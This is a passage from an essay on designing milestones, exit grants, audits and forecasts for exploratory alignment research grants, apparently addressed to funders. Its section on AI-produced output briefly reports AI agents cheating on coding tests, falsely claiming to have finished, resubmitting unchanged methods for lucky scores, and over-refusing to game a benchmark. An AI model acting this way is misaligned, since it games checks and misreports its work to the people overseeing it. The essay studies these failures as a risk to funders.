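ARPA-E doesn't fit this pattern. About 70% of its projects had at least one change of program director, so many directors supervised projects they hadn't chosen. If attachment to one's own choices were a big problem there, new directors should have ended more of these projects. The National Academies committee found no relationship between a change of director and early termination. But it had few terminations to study, and a project that ends early has less time to get a new director, so the test could easily have missed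 an effect. Quarterly ratings that colleagues can see may also make it harder for directors to protect a favourite.

Stopping late costs more with each missed milestone. In the original worked example, an agenda that misses its milestone has a 5.3% chance of being fruitful, so paying $2 million for its next stage loses $0.42 million on average. If it misses a second milestone of the same kind, the chance falls to 2.7%, and one more stage loses $1.19 million on average. After a third miss, the average loss is $1.59 million. Giving a favourite project one more chance is therefore a fairly cheap mistake, and because wrongly ending a fruitful project costs far more, grantmakers have good reason to be forgiving. But favouritism becomes expensive if they fund another stage after every miss.

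One remedy is to let a colleague who didn't choose the project decide whether to renew it. The first grantmaker knows the work best and should still write the case for and against renewal. This would be harder in alignment than in a bank, because the colleague may not understand the research and might stop it for that reason alone. A funder could limit the extra review to grants that have already missed two milestones, where continuing costs more than $1 million in the worked example.

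### Exit grants, notice and write-ups

A grantmaker may also stop too late because they like the grantee and know that ending the grant will leave the grantee without an income. An exit grant makes stopping easier. For two researchers who together cost $150,000 a year, an exit grant covering three months of pay would be $37,500.

In the worked example, 76 of 100 agendas miss the milestone. Giving each of those teams three months of pay would cost $2.85 million, about 9% of the $32 million that the gate adds. Two years at half pay would cost $11.4 million, about 36%, and would be worth it only if the promise attracted better researchers or made them more willing to attempt something difficult. Three months is much easier to justify, even if it only persuades a few teams to report bad news promptly.

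Exit grants can be much larger when a funder leaves a whole field. In 2021 Open Philanthropy ended its criminal justice programme because it had come to think it could do more good elsewhere. It gave about $50 million over three and a half years to Just Impact, a new organisation run by the programme's former staff, so they could keep working and find other donors. Open Philanthropy had based its decision on the relative value of causes, so it made sense to help the work continue without it.

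Giving grantees notice costs less than an exit grant, because money the funder has already promised covers the notice period. If a funder reviews a two-year grant in month 20 and decides not to renew it, the researchers have four months to apply elsewhere. If the review happens in month 24, they have no time left, and the funder may have to offer an exit grant to make up for it. When Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants aimed at the long-term future, a staff member expected it to discontinue more grants than usual but said it generally tried to give organisations time to plan.

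Applicants need notice as well. After the Long-Term Future Fund put its grants on hold in 2023, one person who had applied at the end of April wrote that they had not been told of a decision or a hold, and that the fund had not answered two emails they sent over four months. A manager apologised for missing the emails. The lapse is understandable, since the fund was short of people as well as money. But an applicant who learns in May that the money is uncertain can spend the summer looking for a job instead of waiting for a decision.

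The grantee also needs a reason to write down what went wrong. Once the funding has ended, a researcher has little to gain from spending a month on a paper about a failed idea, and a new employer won't pay for it. The 2017 committee urged ARPA-E to compile lessons from all its projects, including those it had ended, according to Physics Today's *threatened energy research program gets high marks*. The Google DeepMind team's account of sparse autoencoders is the kind of report an alignment funder might hope for. It describes the test, the simpler method that did better and the attempts to fix the original idea, so other groups can judge whether their own plans have the same weakness.

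A month's work on the write-up by the two researchers in the example would cost $12,500. If the write-up had a 1% chance of stopping someone else from spending $2 million on the same failed approach, it would save $20,000 on average. The funder should pay for the write-up whatever the project's result, and ask for enough detail that a reader could tell whether the method can't work or the team just didn't get it to work. The funder could make this payment the final tranche of every exploratory grant, since a researcher can always meet the condition by describing honestly what happened.

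## How do milestones get gamed?

The worked example assumed that researchers would do the same work whether or not a milestone decided their renewal. In practice, they may work towards the milestone instead of the result it stands for, which makes the milestone a less reliable sign of that result. People call this Goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone uses them for control.

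### Four ways a measure fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a decision-maker who cares about a goal, G, but can see only a measure, M. A funder in this position supports whatever scores above some threshold on M. The paper gives four reasons why a high score on M may not mean success on G, and each can affect a common alignment milestone.

Suppose the milestone is a paper accepted at a major conference. In the simplest model, a paper's review score is its true quality plus noise, so a funder who selects for high scores also selects for luck. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports that half of the variation in scores was subjective, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of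 the accepted papers. If half the variation is noise, a paper that scores 10 points above average can be expected to be only 5 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart. It affects every inexact measure, even when nobody is trying to game it.

Benchmark gains are vulnerable to extremal Goodhart, where a measure works in the ordinary range but fails at the extremes. Suppose a benchmark counts how many harmful requests a model refuses. Among ordinary models, a higher score probably means that the model is better at recognising harm. But a team could get close to 100% by training its model to refuse almost everything, which would make it useless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a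 strong form, where it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. A funder will rarely know how common they are, so it should look more closely at a record score than at a moderate improvement.

In causal Goodhart, the funder's own action breaks the link between the milestone and research quality. A funder might notice that its best grantees get the most citations and forum comments, because other researchers use their work. If it then hires a publicist for every grantee, attention will rise without any improvement in the research. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to choosing windmill sites with a model of wind speeds, when building enough windmills would change the wind.

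Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else who has different goals. If a funder renews grants that a well-known researcher praises, grantees can choose questions that the researcher likes. The researcher can also steer the funder's money by praising work that supports their own agenda. Sometimes the reward itself creates the problem, as in the story (possibly a legend) that people in colonial India began breeding cobras because British officials paid for dead ones.

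*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of this list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category. The criticism is fair here because a researcher can fake progress, report only the favourable results or choose a safer question, and these do different amounts of damage.

### Faking, selective reporting and safer questions

In the running example, the next stage costs $2 million, a fruitful agenda is worth $30 million, and 10% of agendas are fruitful. If f is the share of unfruitful agendas that pass, the gated grant is worth:

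- 0.1 × 0.6 × $28 million − 0.9 × f × $2 million = $1.68 million − f × $1.8 million

With f at 20%, this gives the original $1.32 million per agenda. If faking raises f to about 38%, the value falls to $1.0 million, the same as funding every agenda without a gate. This happens if only 22% of the unfruitful teams that would have missed the milestone fake a pass.

How much harm faked milestone results do depends on which teams fake them. If fruitful and unfruitful teams are equally likely to disguise a miss, agendas with a reported miss are as unlikely to succeed as they would be without faking, and the funder is right to stop them. The funder then stops fewer bad agendas, but the milestone keeps some value until every team disguises its misses. The milestone works much less well if honest people with good ideas report their misses while others hide theirs.

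A team can report selectively without making any false statements, for example by running the same test three times and reporting only the best result. If the attempts are independent, an unfruitful agenda's chance of passing rises from 20% to 49%, and a fruitful one's from 60% to 94%. If every team does this, the renewal decision improves, because the milestone becomes easier and the funder ends fewer fruitful agendas. But a pass then raises the chance that an agenda is fruitful to only 18%, not 25%, so a funder that doesn't know about the extra attempts may scale the grant too readily. If only the unfruitful teams retry, the gated grant is worth $0.80 million, less than the same grant without a gate.

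A researcher who chooses a safer question may do excellent work and report it honestly. Suppose nobody fakes, but all researchers switch to safer work that would be worth $22 million if fruitful. With the same pass rates, the gated grant is worth $0.84 million per agenda, again less than the $1.0 million from funding the original work without a gate. Researchers would presumably switch because safer work is more likely to pass. But even if the pass rates rose to 80% for fruitful agendas and 40% for unfruitful ones, the grant would be worth only $0.88 million per agenda.

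| What the teams do | Fruitful agendas that pass | Unfruitful agendas that pass | Chance of fruitfulness after a pass | Value of the gated grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaming | 60% | 20% | 25% | $1.32M |
| Half of the unfruitful teams that would miss fake a pass | 60% | 60% | 10% | $0.60M |
| Half of all teams that would miss fake a pass | 80% | 60% | 13% | $1.16M |
| All teams report the best of three attempts | 94% | 49% | 18% | $1.74M |
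| All teams choose safer work, with unchanged pass rates | 60% | 20% | 25% | $0.84M |

The move to safer work is especially hard for a funder to notice because the funder never sees the more ambitious proposals that people decided not to write. Exactly as many teams pass as before, and a pass is just as informative. If the funder estimates the gate's value from the proposals it now receives, the gate will appear to add $0.64 million per agenda, twice the original figure, because funding all of these less valuable agendas would gain only $0.2 million each.

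Safer work isn't always worse for the funder. If it also had a better chance of being fruitful, say 12%, the gated grant would be worth $1.09 million at the original pass rates. A funder should worry mainly about researchers who give up a lot of potential value for a slightly better chance of renewal.

### Why rewarding papers can reduce thinking

Even an honest researcher has to divide their time between work the funder can measure and work it can't. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem. One of its examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity or creative thinking.

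Suppose a theorist can write papers, which the funder counts, or think about the central problem, which it can't observe. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best reward for the measured task has the same sign as:

- B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the funder of another hour on papers, and B₂ is the value of another hour of thinking. C₁₂ and C₂₂ describe how the theorist's personal cost of thinking rises with time spent on each task, and their ratio is the number of hours of thinking that each extra hour on papers displaces. If an hour on papers is worth $100, an hour of thinking is worth $300, and each hour on papers displaces half an hour of thinking, the result is $100 − $150, or −$50, so the funder shouldn't reward papers at all, even though it values them.

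The answer changes if writing helps the theorist think. If each hour on papers led to an extra 12 minutes of useful thinking, the result would be $100 + $60, or $160, and rewarding papers would make sense. Writing probably helps up to a point, since authors often find mistakes when they explain an argument, but a fourth short paper on the same result is much less likely to help.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show when a fixed wage is best. A homeowner wants a builder to finish on time, which is easy to check, and to take care over details, which isn't. Without a bonus, the builder is willing to work a certain number of hours and divide them as the homeowner prefers. With any bonus for finishing on time, the builder puts every hour into speed. If a job done with no care is worthless, the homeowner should pay a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

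The assumptions are extreme. A real builder would still take some care, and most alignment researchers want to solve the problem for its own sake. But a gate is a much stronger incentive than a small bonus, since it can determine whether the researcher has an income next year. The result is a good argument for paying a theorist a salary for a fixed period without counting papers.

Staged funding gives grantees an extra reason to make their work look good just before each review. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) models a venture capitalist who can abandon a start-up between payments. The founder responds with "window dressing", improving short-term performance so that the investor is less likely to shut the company down. An earlier version, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (Cornelli and Yosha, 1997), finds that the founder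 will always do this if the investor holds an ordinary mix of debt and shares.

Investors can discourage founders from exaggerating results by holding a security that they can exchange for a large part of the company. Exaggerated results make the investor more likely to exchange it, so the founder risks losing much of the ownership. A grantmaker has no shares to claim, but it can still make exaggeration risky by checking the best results most closely. A team that reports a breakthrough could expect an outside group to try to reproduce it before the grant grows, while a team that reports modest progress would get only a short review.

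### What changes when AI produces the output

Counting papers, code or proofs works as a milestone only if they are hard to produce without good ideas. Language models have made them easier to produce without good ideas. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to June 2024. After researchers outside core AI fields began using language models in their writing, they posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive.

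Good writing also became a less reliable sign of good research. More complex prose made a paper more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if it was written without AI help, but less likely if it was AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. The study can't prove that AI caused these changes, and its method of detecting AI use is imperfect. The AI systems it covers were also much weaker than today's, so the increase in output may be larger now.

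Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could do the research in addition to writing it up. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed their own computing problems, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Each agent used less than half of its $3,000 budget for model fees, though computing for the experiments cost extra.

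The original authors then reviewed the results and rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests failed. When automated reviewers criticised the studies, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but didn't change the approach. A funder that checked for a finished paper, working code and many experiments would have passed both projects, but someone who knew the subject would have failed them.

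The trial was small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems, but newer models may do better. For now, the result suggests that experts can still tell good research from bad by judging a paper's substance, in cases where knowing that the paper exists isn't enough.

AI does better when the target is already a number. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents reduce ten measurable faults in small language models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and on all seven the best AI method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so a team of five spent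 about $130 on model fees to reach that point, plus the cost of graphics processors.

The comparison favoured the agents, because they could test and improve about 150 methods while the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas. Anthropic makes the agents' model and employs two of the researchers or supports them through its fellows programme. But the improvements were real, since the best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. A gain on a public alignment benchmark may therefore be real and useful, yet provide little evidence about a grantee's central idea if anyone with a few hundred dollars could have achieved it.

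Suppose that, with AI help, 95% of fruitful agendas and 90% of unfruitful ones meet an output milestone. An agenda that passes then has only a 10.5% chance of being fruitful, up from 10% before the test. Making continued funding depend on the milestone adds $40,000 in value per agenda before costs, and a $25,000 review would use up most of that.

Grantees may now sometimes pass a milestone with a false result in good faith, because they trusted the AI agent that produced it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. It also cites convincing but false AI-written proofs.

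Bowkis and colleagues expect these errors to become harder to spot, because training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of. The mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues also think that as AI does more of the research, human researchers will be in much the same position as a funding body judging what a grant produced.

They also warn against treating many AI-written papers as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose each of ten papers, taken alone, would double the odds that an agenda is fruitful. If the papers were independent, together they would raise the chance from 10% to 99%. If all ten relied on the same untested assumption, and the other nine therefore added no evidence to the first, they would raise it to only 18%.

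AI help may also draw researchers towards safer questions. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared American researchers' more AI-assisted proposals with their less AI-assisted ones. The more AI-assisted proposals were closer in content to projects that the same agency had recently funded. Among funded grants, high AI use was associated with a drop of 4 to 5 percentiles in distinctiveness compared with low use. The difference seems to be about content as well as style, because having a model rewrite old abstracts barely changed their distinctiveness.

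At the NIH, proposals with more AI involvement were more likely to win funding, and those grants produced about 5% more papers but no clear increase in highly cited ones. These are correlations, and researchers may use AI more often for routine projects. Even so, a funder would have seen an improvement by counting papers but not by looking for important ones.

### The grantmaker's own incentives

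Grantmakers can game milestones too. The person who chose a grant often sets its milestone, decides whether the team met it, and reports on the portfolio to a manager or donor. A high pass rate makes that person's choices look good even if the milestones were easy. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which raises the measure without teaching the pupils anything. A grantmaker who quietly accepts a weaker result is doing something similar, although changing a badly chosen milestone can be sensible.

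A grantmaker who is attached to a past choice, as in Staw's experiment with the failing division, would have the same effect without planning to deceive anyone. If a grantmaker finds an excuse to continue half of the agendas that miss, whatever their quality, the gate adds $0.16 million per agenda instead of $0.32 million. The funder could compare how often each grantmaker excuses a miss, but this would be a poor way to judge individuals, because someone who supports slow theoretical work should excuse more misses than someone who funds quick experiments.

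A grantmaker may also be too strict, because false passes are easier to see than false stops. A grantmaker who wants to avoid visible failures might choose safe projects from the start, so the funder loses ambitious work before any researcher has reacted to a milestone.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument also applies to a funder's own staff. A funder can easily measure how much money its staff distribute and how many projects reach their milestones, but not how carefully those staff judged a difficult theory. If it promotes people for the first two, they will spend less time on careful judgement.

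### Several measures and hidden tests

Using several measures makes milestones harder to game. Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks and combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

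Requiring grantees to succeed on every measure can do more harm than the gaming it prevents. If the funder required two independent milestones like the one in the running example, only 36% of fruitful agendas would meet both, and the gated grant would be worth $0.94 million, less than a grant with no gate. If the two milestones were easier, so that 90% of fruitful agendas and 50% of unfruitful ones met each, the gated grant would be worth $1.82 million. So the funder should make each measure easier as it adds more of them.

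Funders could also keep part of the test secret. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), a paper on transparency in AI systems, accepts that people can game a measure more easily once they know it, but argues that outsiders need to know what a system optimises to understand it properly. Similarly, a researcher can't plan for a renewal or challenge an unfair standard if the funder hides its criteria.

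Hiding test cases does less harm than hiding criteria. Suppose the funder of the "accidental input" project tells the researchers that their definition must sort cases as outside experts do, and shows them 20 of the 40 test cases. If the finished definition gets 19 of the visible cases right but only 11 of the hidden ones, the researchers have probably fitted it to the examples. They should then be able to see the hidden cases and object to any bad ones. The funder would need new cases for the next review, since the researchers could fit their definition to the ones they had seen.

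### Outside judges and audits

Judges from outside the funder have no past grant to defend, though in a field this small they may be the grantee's friends or rivals. They also have to be experts. The original authors could judge the AI-written papers well because they had spent months on the same questions, but such reviews take days, which is partly why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

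AI reviewers are cheaper, but a grantee can more easily try several and pick the most favourable. In the same experiments, they flagged many of the faults that the experts later considered decisive, but mixed them with minor complaints. One lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its assessment too much weight in their final reports. A grantee could deliberately rely on a lenient tool, so the funder should choose the reviewer. Since both papers were bad, the experiments can't show whether AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

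An audit can catch faking and hidden attempts. Chen and colleagues had AI monitors search the full logs of 1,601 attempted methods and confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The agents also had to describe each method in writing before they saw its result, so they couldn't invent a justification afterwards. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined cheat might have escaped it.

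A human team could likewise record each planned test in advance and log every attempt. It should be free to change the plan, as exploratory work requires, provided it dates the change and gives a reason. In the running example, checking a random fifth of the 24 teams that pass would cost about $120,000, at $25,000 per check. The checks would be worth the money if they stopped a single false pass, which wastes $2 million.

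*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), a simulation of firms that adapt to regulation, recommends combining fixed thresholds with random audits where the law allows. Regulators would choose at random which firms to inspect, but would keep the rules public and let firms contest the outcome. Simulated firms are weak evidence about researchers, but the approach suits grants because grantees can know the standard without knowing whether they will face a full audit. However, an audit won't show whether an honest team could have chosen a more ambitious question.

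### Negative results and later payment

Giving credit for negative results makes hiding failures less attractive. But if any failed attempt counts, every team can pass and the milestone is useless. AI agents make this problem worse because they can produce weak negative results with little effort. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied tried six signals from inside a model, found that none worked well, and wrote a paper with a general negative conclusion. The expert reviewer called this "a huge leap". A funder should give credit only for real negative results, and it will usually need an expert to tell them from failed attempts.

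Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A funder could pay an engineer to build a test set by a certain date and pay a theorist a fixed salary to work on the definition. The engineer's milestone would then take none of the theorist's time. Splitting the work this way is harder when the grant funds only one person, or when the theorist learns most by building the test.

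Payment after the fact can reward ambition directly. Suppose renewal is worth $150,000 to a team, and switching to a safer question would raise its chance of renewal by 20 percentage points. The switch is then worth $30,000 to the team. If the ambitious question has a 10% chance of success, a $300,000 prize for success would cancel that advantage. The prize would cost the funder an average of $30,000 per team, while the move to safer work in the earlier example, with the higher pass rates, costs it $440,000 per agenda.

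This calculation assumes that the team doesn't mind risk or delay, but most people do and would want a larger prize. Later judges could also mistake a famous result for a useful one. Researchers need a salary while they work, so a prize can only supplement a grant. If the funder might close before anyone knows the result, it would have to set the prize money aside at the start. Otherwise, few researchers would give up a likely renewal for the prize.

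## How should milestones for an exploratory grant be written?

A funder should base each milestone on the decision it will have to make, which is whether to renew, scale, redirect or end the grant. "The team will publish two papers by month 12" is easy to check, but if the team publishes them, the funder still doesn't know which option to choose.

### Four kinds of milestone

An input milestone is something the grantee needs for the work, such as a new hire. If a mathematician was due to start in month 2 and hasn't started by month 6, the funder can extend the end date or hold back money that the team can't use yet. Meeting the milestone isn't in itself a reason to renew the grant, as with Resolution's hiring condition.

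An output milestone is a finished product, such as a paper or a set of test cases. It makes sense when the funder is paying for the product itself, and it gives reviewers something to read. But meeting one is a poor reason to renew a grant, especially now that AI systems can produce a complete but unconvincing paper within days.

A learning milestone is a specific question that the team agrees to answer by a set date, and the team meets it whichever answer it finds. Learning milestones are the most useful kind for deciding whether to renew, redirect or end exploratory work. But a team can meet one by choosing a question whose answer is obvious or unimportant, so the funder should check beforehand that its decision would depend on the answer.

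An effect milestone is met when other people use the result, for example when an AI company adopts a new definition in its safety tests. Meeting one is a good reason to expand a grant, but it usually happens too late to inform the first renewal decision.

### Testing the cheapest decisive assumption first

"Discovery-Driven Planning", a 1995 article by Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan about new business ventures, describes a way to find good learning milestones. A company starts with the result that would make the venture worthwhile, works backwards to what would have to be true, and tests those assumptions at a series of checkpoints. McGrath gives an example on the website of her consultancy, the Rita McGrath Group. If a plan needs 10% of a website's visitors to click through, the company can put up a website and count how many do. In Dialogue's *Look before you flop*, she explains that a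 company releases more money only as the results justify it, and redirects or stops the project if a key assumption fails.

The management scholar Clayton Christensen recommends putting the "deal killers" and the cheapest tests near the top of the list of tests, in an extract that the consultancy republished as *Professor Clay Christensen endorses DDP* (2008). He contrasts this with the usual review process, in which project teams know how good their numbers must look and adjust their assumptions until the numbers look that good.

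The project to define "accidental input" depends on outside experts agreeing about which inputs are accidental. If they don't, no definition can match their judgement. Paying five experts $1,000 a day to spend half a day each sorting examples would cost $2,500. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they disagree too much for the project to continue. Searching for a definition would take the two researchers ten months and cost $125,000, with an 80% chance of failure.

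If the funder pays for the experts first, the two tests cost $2,500 + 80% × $125,000, or $102,500 on average. In the opposite order they cost $125,000 + 20% × $2,500, or $125,500. Asking the experts first saves $23,000, even though the search is four times as likely to stop the project. If the tests are independent, it is cheapest to start with the one that has the highest chance of stopping the project per dollar.

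McGrath sells courses on discovery-driven planning, so her recommendation is weak evidence that it works. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision‐making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reports four randomised trials of a similar approach, with 759 firms. Founders who learned to treat their ideas as hypotheses were more likely to abandon them. The results also suggested that these founders made a few major changes of direction, rather than none or many. A funder would hope for these effects, though the higher rate of abandonment doesn't show that founders dropped the right ideas.

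### Stopping rules and changing questions

A funder can add a stopping rule to a list of assumptions, since the list alone doesn't require anyone to act when an assumption fails. For example, the grant could end if no definition sorts at least 36 of 40 test cases correctly by month 12.

In experiments with senior executives, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, 1997) found a strong tendency to continue with new products that were failing. Neither better information nor asking the executives to set their own stopping rules at launch reduced it much. The most effective remedies were committing the executives to a rule already set for them and bringing in a new person to make the decision. The new person did slightly better, but neither remedy removed the bias completely. A grantmaker who privately notes what would change their mind is relying on one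 of the weaker remedies. This is another reason to let a colleague make the decision, or at least set the rule.

The main objection to fixed rules is that the question changes during exploratory research. ARC's 2025 problem statement was much clearer than anything it had before, and a milestone set in 2022 would have tested work that its researchers had good reason to drop. MacMillan makes a similar point about business plans, advising companies in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton "to know from the start that the plan is wrong".

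A funder can let the team rewrite its milestones on the record. The team dates and explains each change, as it does for changes to its planned tests, and states what it already knew about its chances of meeting the old milestone. Someone who didn't choose the grant approves the change. The old milestone stays in the record, marked as met, missed or no longer relevant, and the date of the next gate doesn't move. A team that found a better question can then show why it is better, and the reviewer can see if a team has changed its question three times without answering any version.

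This doesn't help if the researchers can't yet state a precise question. In that case, the funder could pay for six months and make a precise question the first milestone.

### Milestones as forecasts

A funder can state a milestone as a forecast by attaching a probability, such as "a 20% chance of a working definition by month 12". The probability shows how ambitious the milestone is. A funder that gave a milestone a 20% chance at the start can't reasonably treat a miss as a surprise.

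*Predicting Progress* (Wu, 2024) describes a pilot of this approach by the Federation of American Scientists (a policy group) and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Twenty experts each reviewed one of five life-science proposals. Each proposal had two milestones, and the experts forecast the chance of reaching each one, then separately rated how much it would matter. Reviewers liked making the two judgments separately because they might otherwise rate an unlikely result as unimportant.

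Some milestones had loopholes. One required researchers to screen tens of thousands of genes from viruses that infect bacteria and publish "promising" interactions. A team could meet it without finding anything useful. As Wu points out, a loophole makes a milestone more likely to be met but less valuable when it is. The reviewer who raised the problem suggested dividing the milestone into five steps, including a check that the genes worked under test conditions. Wu concludes that a programme manager or the reviewers should write the milestones, with the applicants' advice if needed, rather than leaving applicants to write them alone.

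A precise milestone can still leave the method open. Another proposal promised to reduce antibiotic resistance by 90% in one strain of bacteria living in a 300-gallon fish tank. The researchers could change the strain or the delivery method if their first choice failed. For a theory grant, the funder should likewise fix the question and the standard of proof but let the researchers choose the mathematics.

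The pilot shows that reviewers can use this format. It had no comparison group, and the proposals weren't competing for real grants, so it doesn't show whether the format leads to better decisions.

### How accurate are grantmakers' forecasts?

Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts* page. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analyses the results. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready to score, and they had marked 743 as true or false.

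| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 86 | 17% |
| 20–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 40–60% | 251 | 53% |
| 60–80% | 224 | 67% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Forecasters are well calibrated if things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Open Philanthropy's staff were reasonably well calibrated except in their most confident predictions, only five of which came true out of eight. If such predictions were right 95% of the time, a result that bad would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. The funder should therefore be skeptical of near-certain predictions, but eight are too few to calculate an exact correction.

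Calibration alone isn't enough, because someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't predict any of them. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true prediction as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.250. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, about the same as a forecaster who calls 68% of events correctly and claims 68% confidence each time. Most of the forecasts took seconds or minutes, so more careful ones might do better.

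Longer forecasts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but only 13% were for four or more years ahead. Prieto suggests staff may have avoided long-range questions that looked too hard. So the result doesn't show that a grantmaker can predict a theory's progress over five years as accurately as it can predict a hire within one year.

A more serious flaw is that the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could have interpreted an unclear result generously. Also, of the 1,345 predictions ready to be scored, 487 were overdue, often because staff scored them only when considering a renewal. Another 115 were labeled "not assessed", in some cases because the wording was too vague to score.

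GiveWell's more recent experience was similar. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 forecasts with known results, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Events that staff thought unlikely happened slightly more often than they expected, and likely ones slightly less often. Staff and grantees were often too optimistic about timing. GiveWell also couldn't score some forecasts on time because they depended on its own unfinished analyses. An alignment funder could make the same mistake if it planned for an expert to judge a theorem in month 12 but didn't start looking for the expert until month 11.

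Coefficient Giving closed its fund for forecasting projects in March 2026, but its grantmakers still often predict the results of their grants. The evidence supports using these forecasts for events that somebody can clearly check, but it is weaker for conceptual results, which Prieto didn't report separately. One of Open Philanthropy's examples was a 75% chance that a trusted expert would consider a grantee's work "very good" after two years. To make this easier to score, the funder could name three theorists in advance and ask whether at least two would use the grantee's new definition in their own research. The forecast would then be about the theorists' opinions, which might be wrong, but the grantmaker couldn't choose a friendly judge afterwards.

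### An 18-month theory grant

Suppose a funder gives the two "accidental input" researchers $225,000 for 18 months. The researchers hope to base their definition on the probability a language model assigns to a piece of text. The funder will decide what to do next in month 15, so the researchers will have three months' notice if it ends the grant.

| Uncertainty | Evidence sought | Date | Forecast | Who judges | What the funder does |
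|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do experts agree on which inputs are accidental? | Five experts separately sort 60 texts, and at least four of them agree on 40 or more | Month 2 | 80% | The funder's staff count the answers | Agreement: continue. Disagreement: end |
| Can a definition of the planned kind match the experts? | A definition that sorts at least 36 of 40 agreed cases correctly, with 20 cases hidden, or a proof that none can | Month 12 | 20% definition, 20% proof, 60% neither | Two outside theorists | Definition: renew. Proof: redirect. Neither: end, unless a partial result earns one six-month extension |
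| Does the definition predict anything new about real models? | The team names three kinds of ordinary text in advance, and at least two make a model misbehave at twice its usual rate | Month 14 | 40% if there is a definition | An outside engineer | Yes: scale. No: renew at the same size |

The forecasts for month 12 assume that the experts have agreed. The chance of reaching the result that would justify scaling is therefore 80% × 20% × 40%, or 6.4%. A funder that expected to scale half its theory grants could see from this table that its plans were unrealistic.

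If the experts disagree, the funder finds out after spending about $25,000 on salaries and can save the remaining $200,000. It could save more by asking the experts before making the grant.

The experts cost $2,500. Two theorists for four days each would add $8,000, and an engineer for five days would add $5,000. If the researchers also spent a month on reports, costing $12,500, the total would be $28,000. In the original worked example, scaled down to a next stage of $225,000, the gate is worth about $36,000. The plan is therefore only just worth its cost, so the funder should keep the reports short. For a much smaller grant, the funder might keep only the first row.

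### If the researchers prove that the idea can't work

In month 9, the researchers prove that every definition of the planned kind must misclassify some honest but garbled requests as attacks. The theorists check the proof and confirm that it covers the kind of definition named in the table. They also find that any such definition must misclassify at least five of the forty cases, so none can get 36 right.

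The second question now has a clear answer, so the funder follows the table and redirects the work. At month 10 the team still has $100,000, which it can use to study definitions based on what happens inside the model as it reads the text. The funder adds a row for this question, with its own date, forecast and judge. It marks the test on real models as no longer relevant, because there is no definition to test.

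The funder hasn't promised to pay for the new idea after month 18. In month 15, the funder should compare it with other proposals as if it came from strangers. If the theorists give it an 8% chance of being fruitful and the break-even probability is still 6.7%, the funder should renew the grant at the same size. If they give it a 4% chance, the funder should end the grant, pay for a write-up of the proof and perhaps offer an exit grant. The proof is good evidence that the researchers are capable, but it doesn't show that their next idea will work.

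### If there is no answer but a promising partial proof

In month 12, the researchers have neither a working definition nor a proof that none exists. They have proved that a definition would work for a very simple language model that predicts each word from the word before it.

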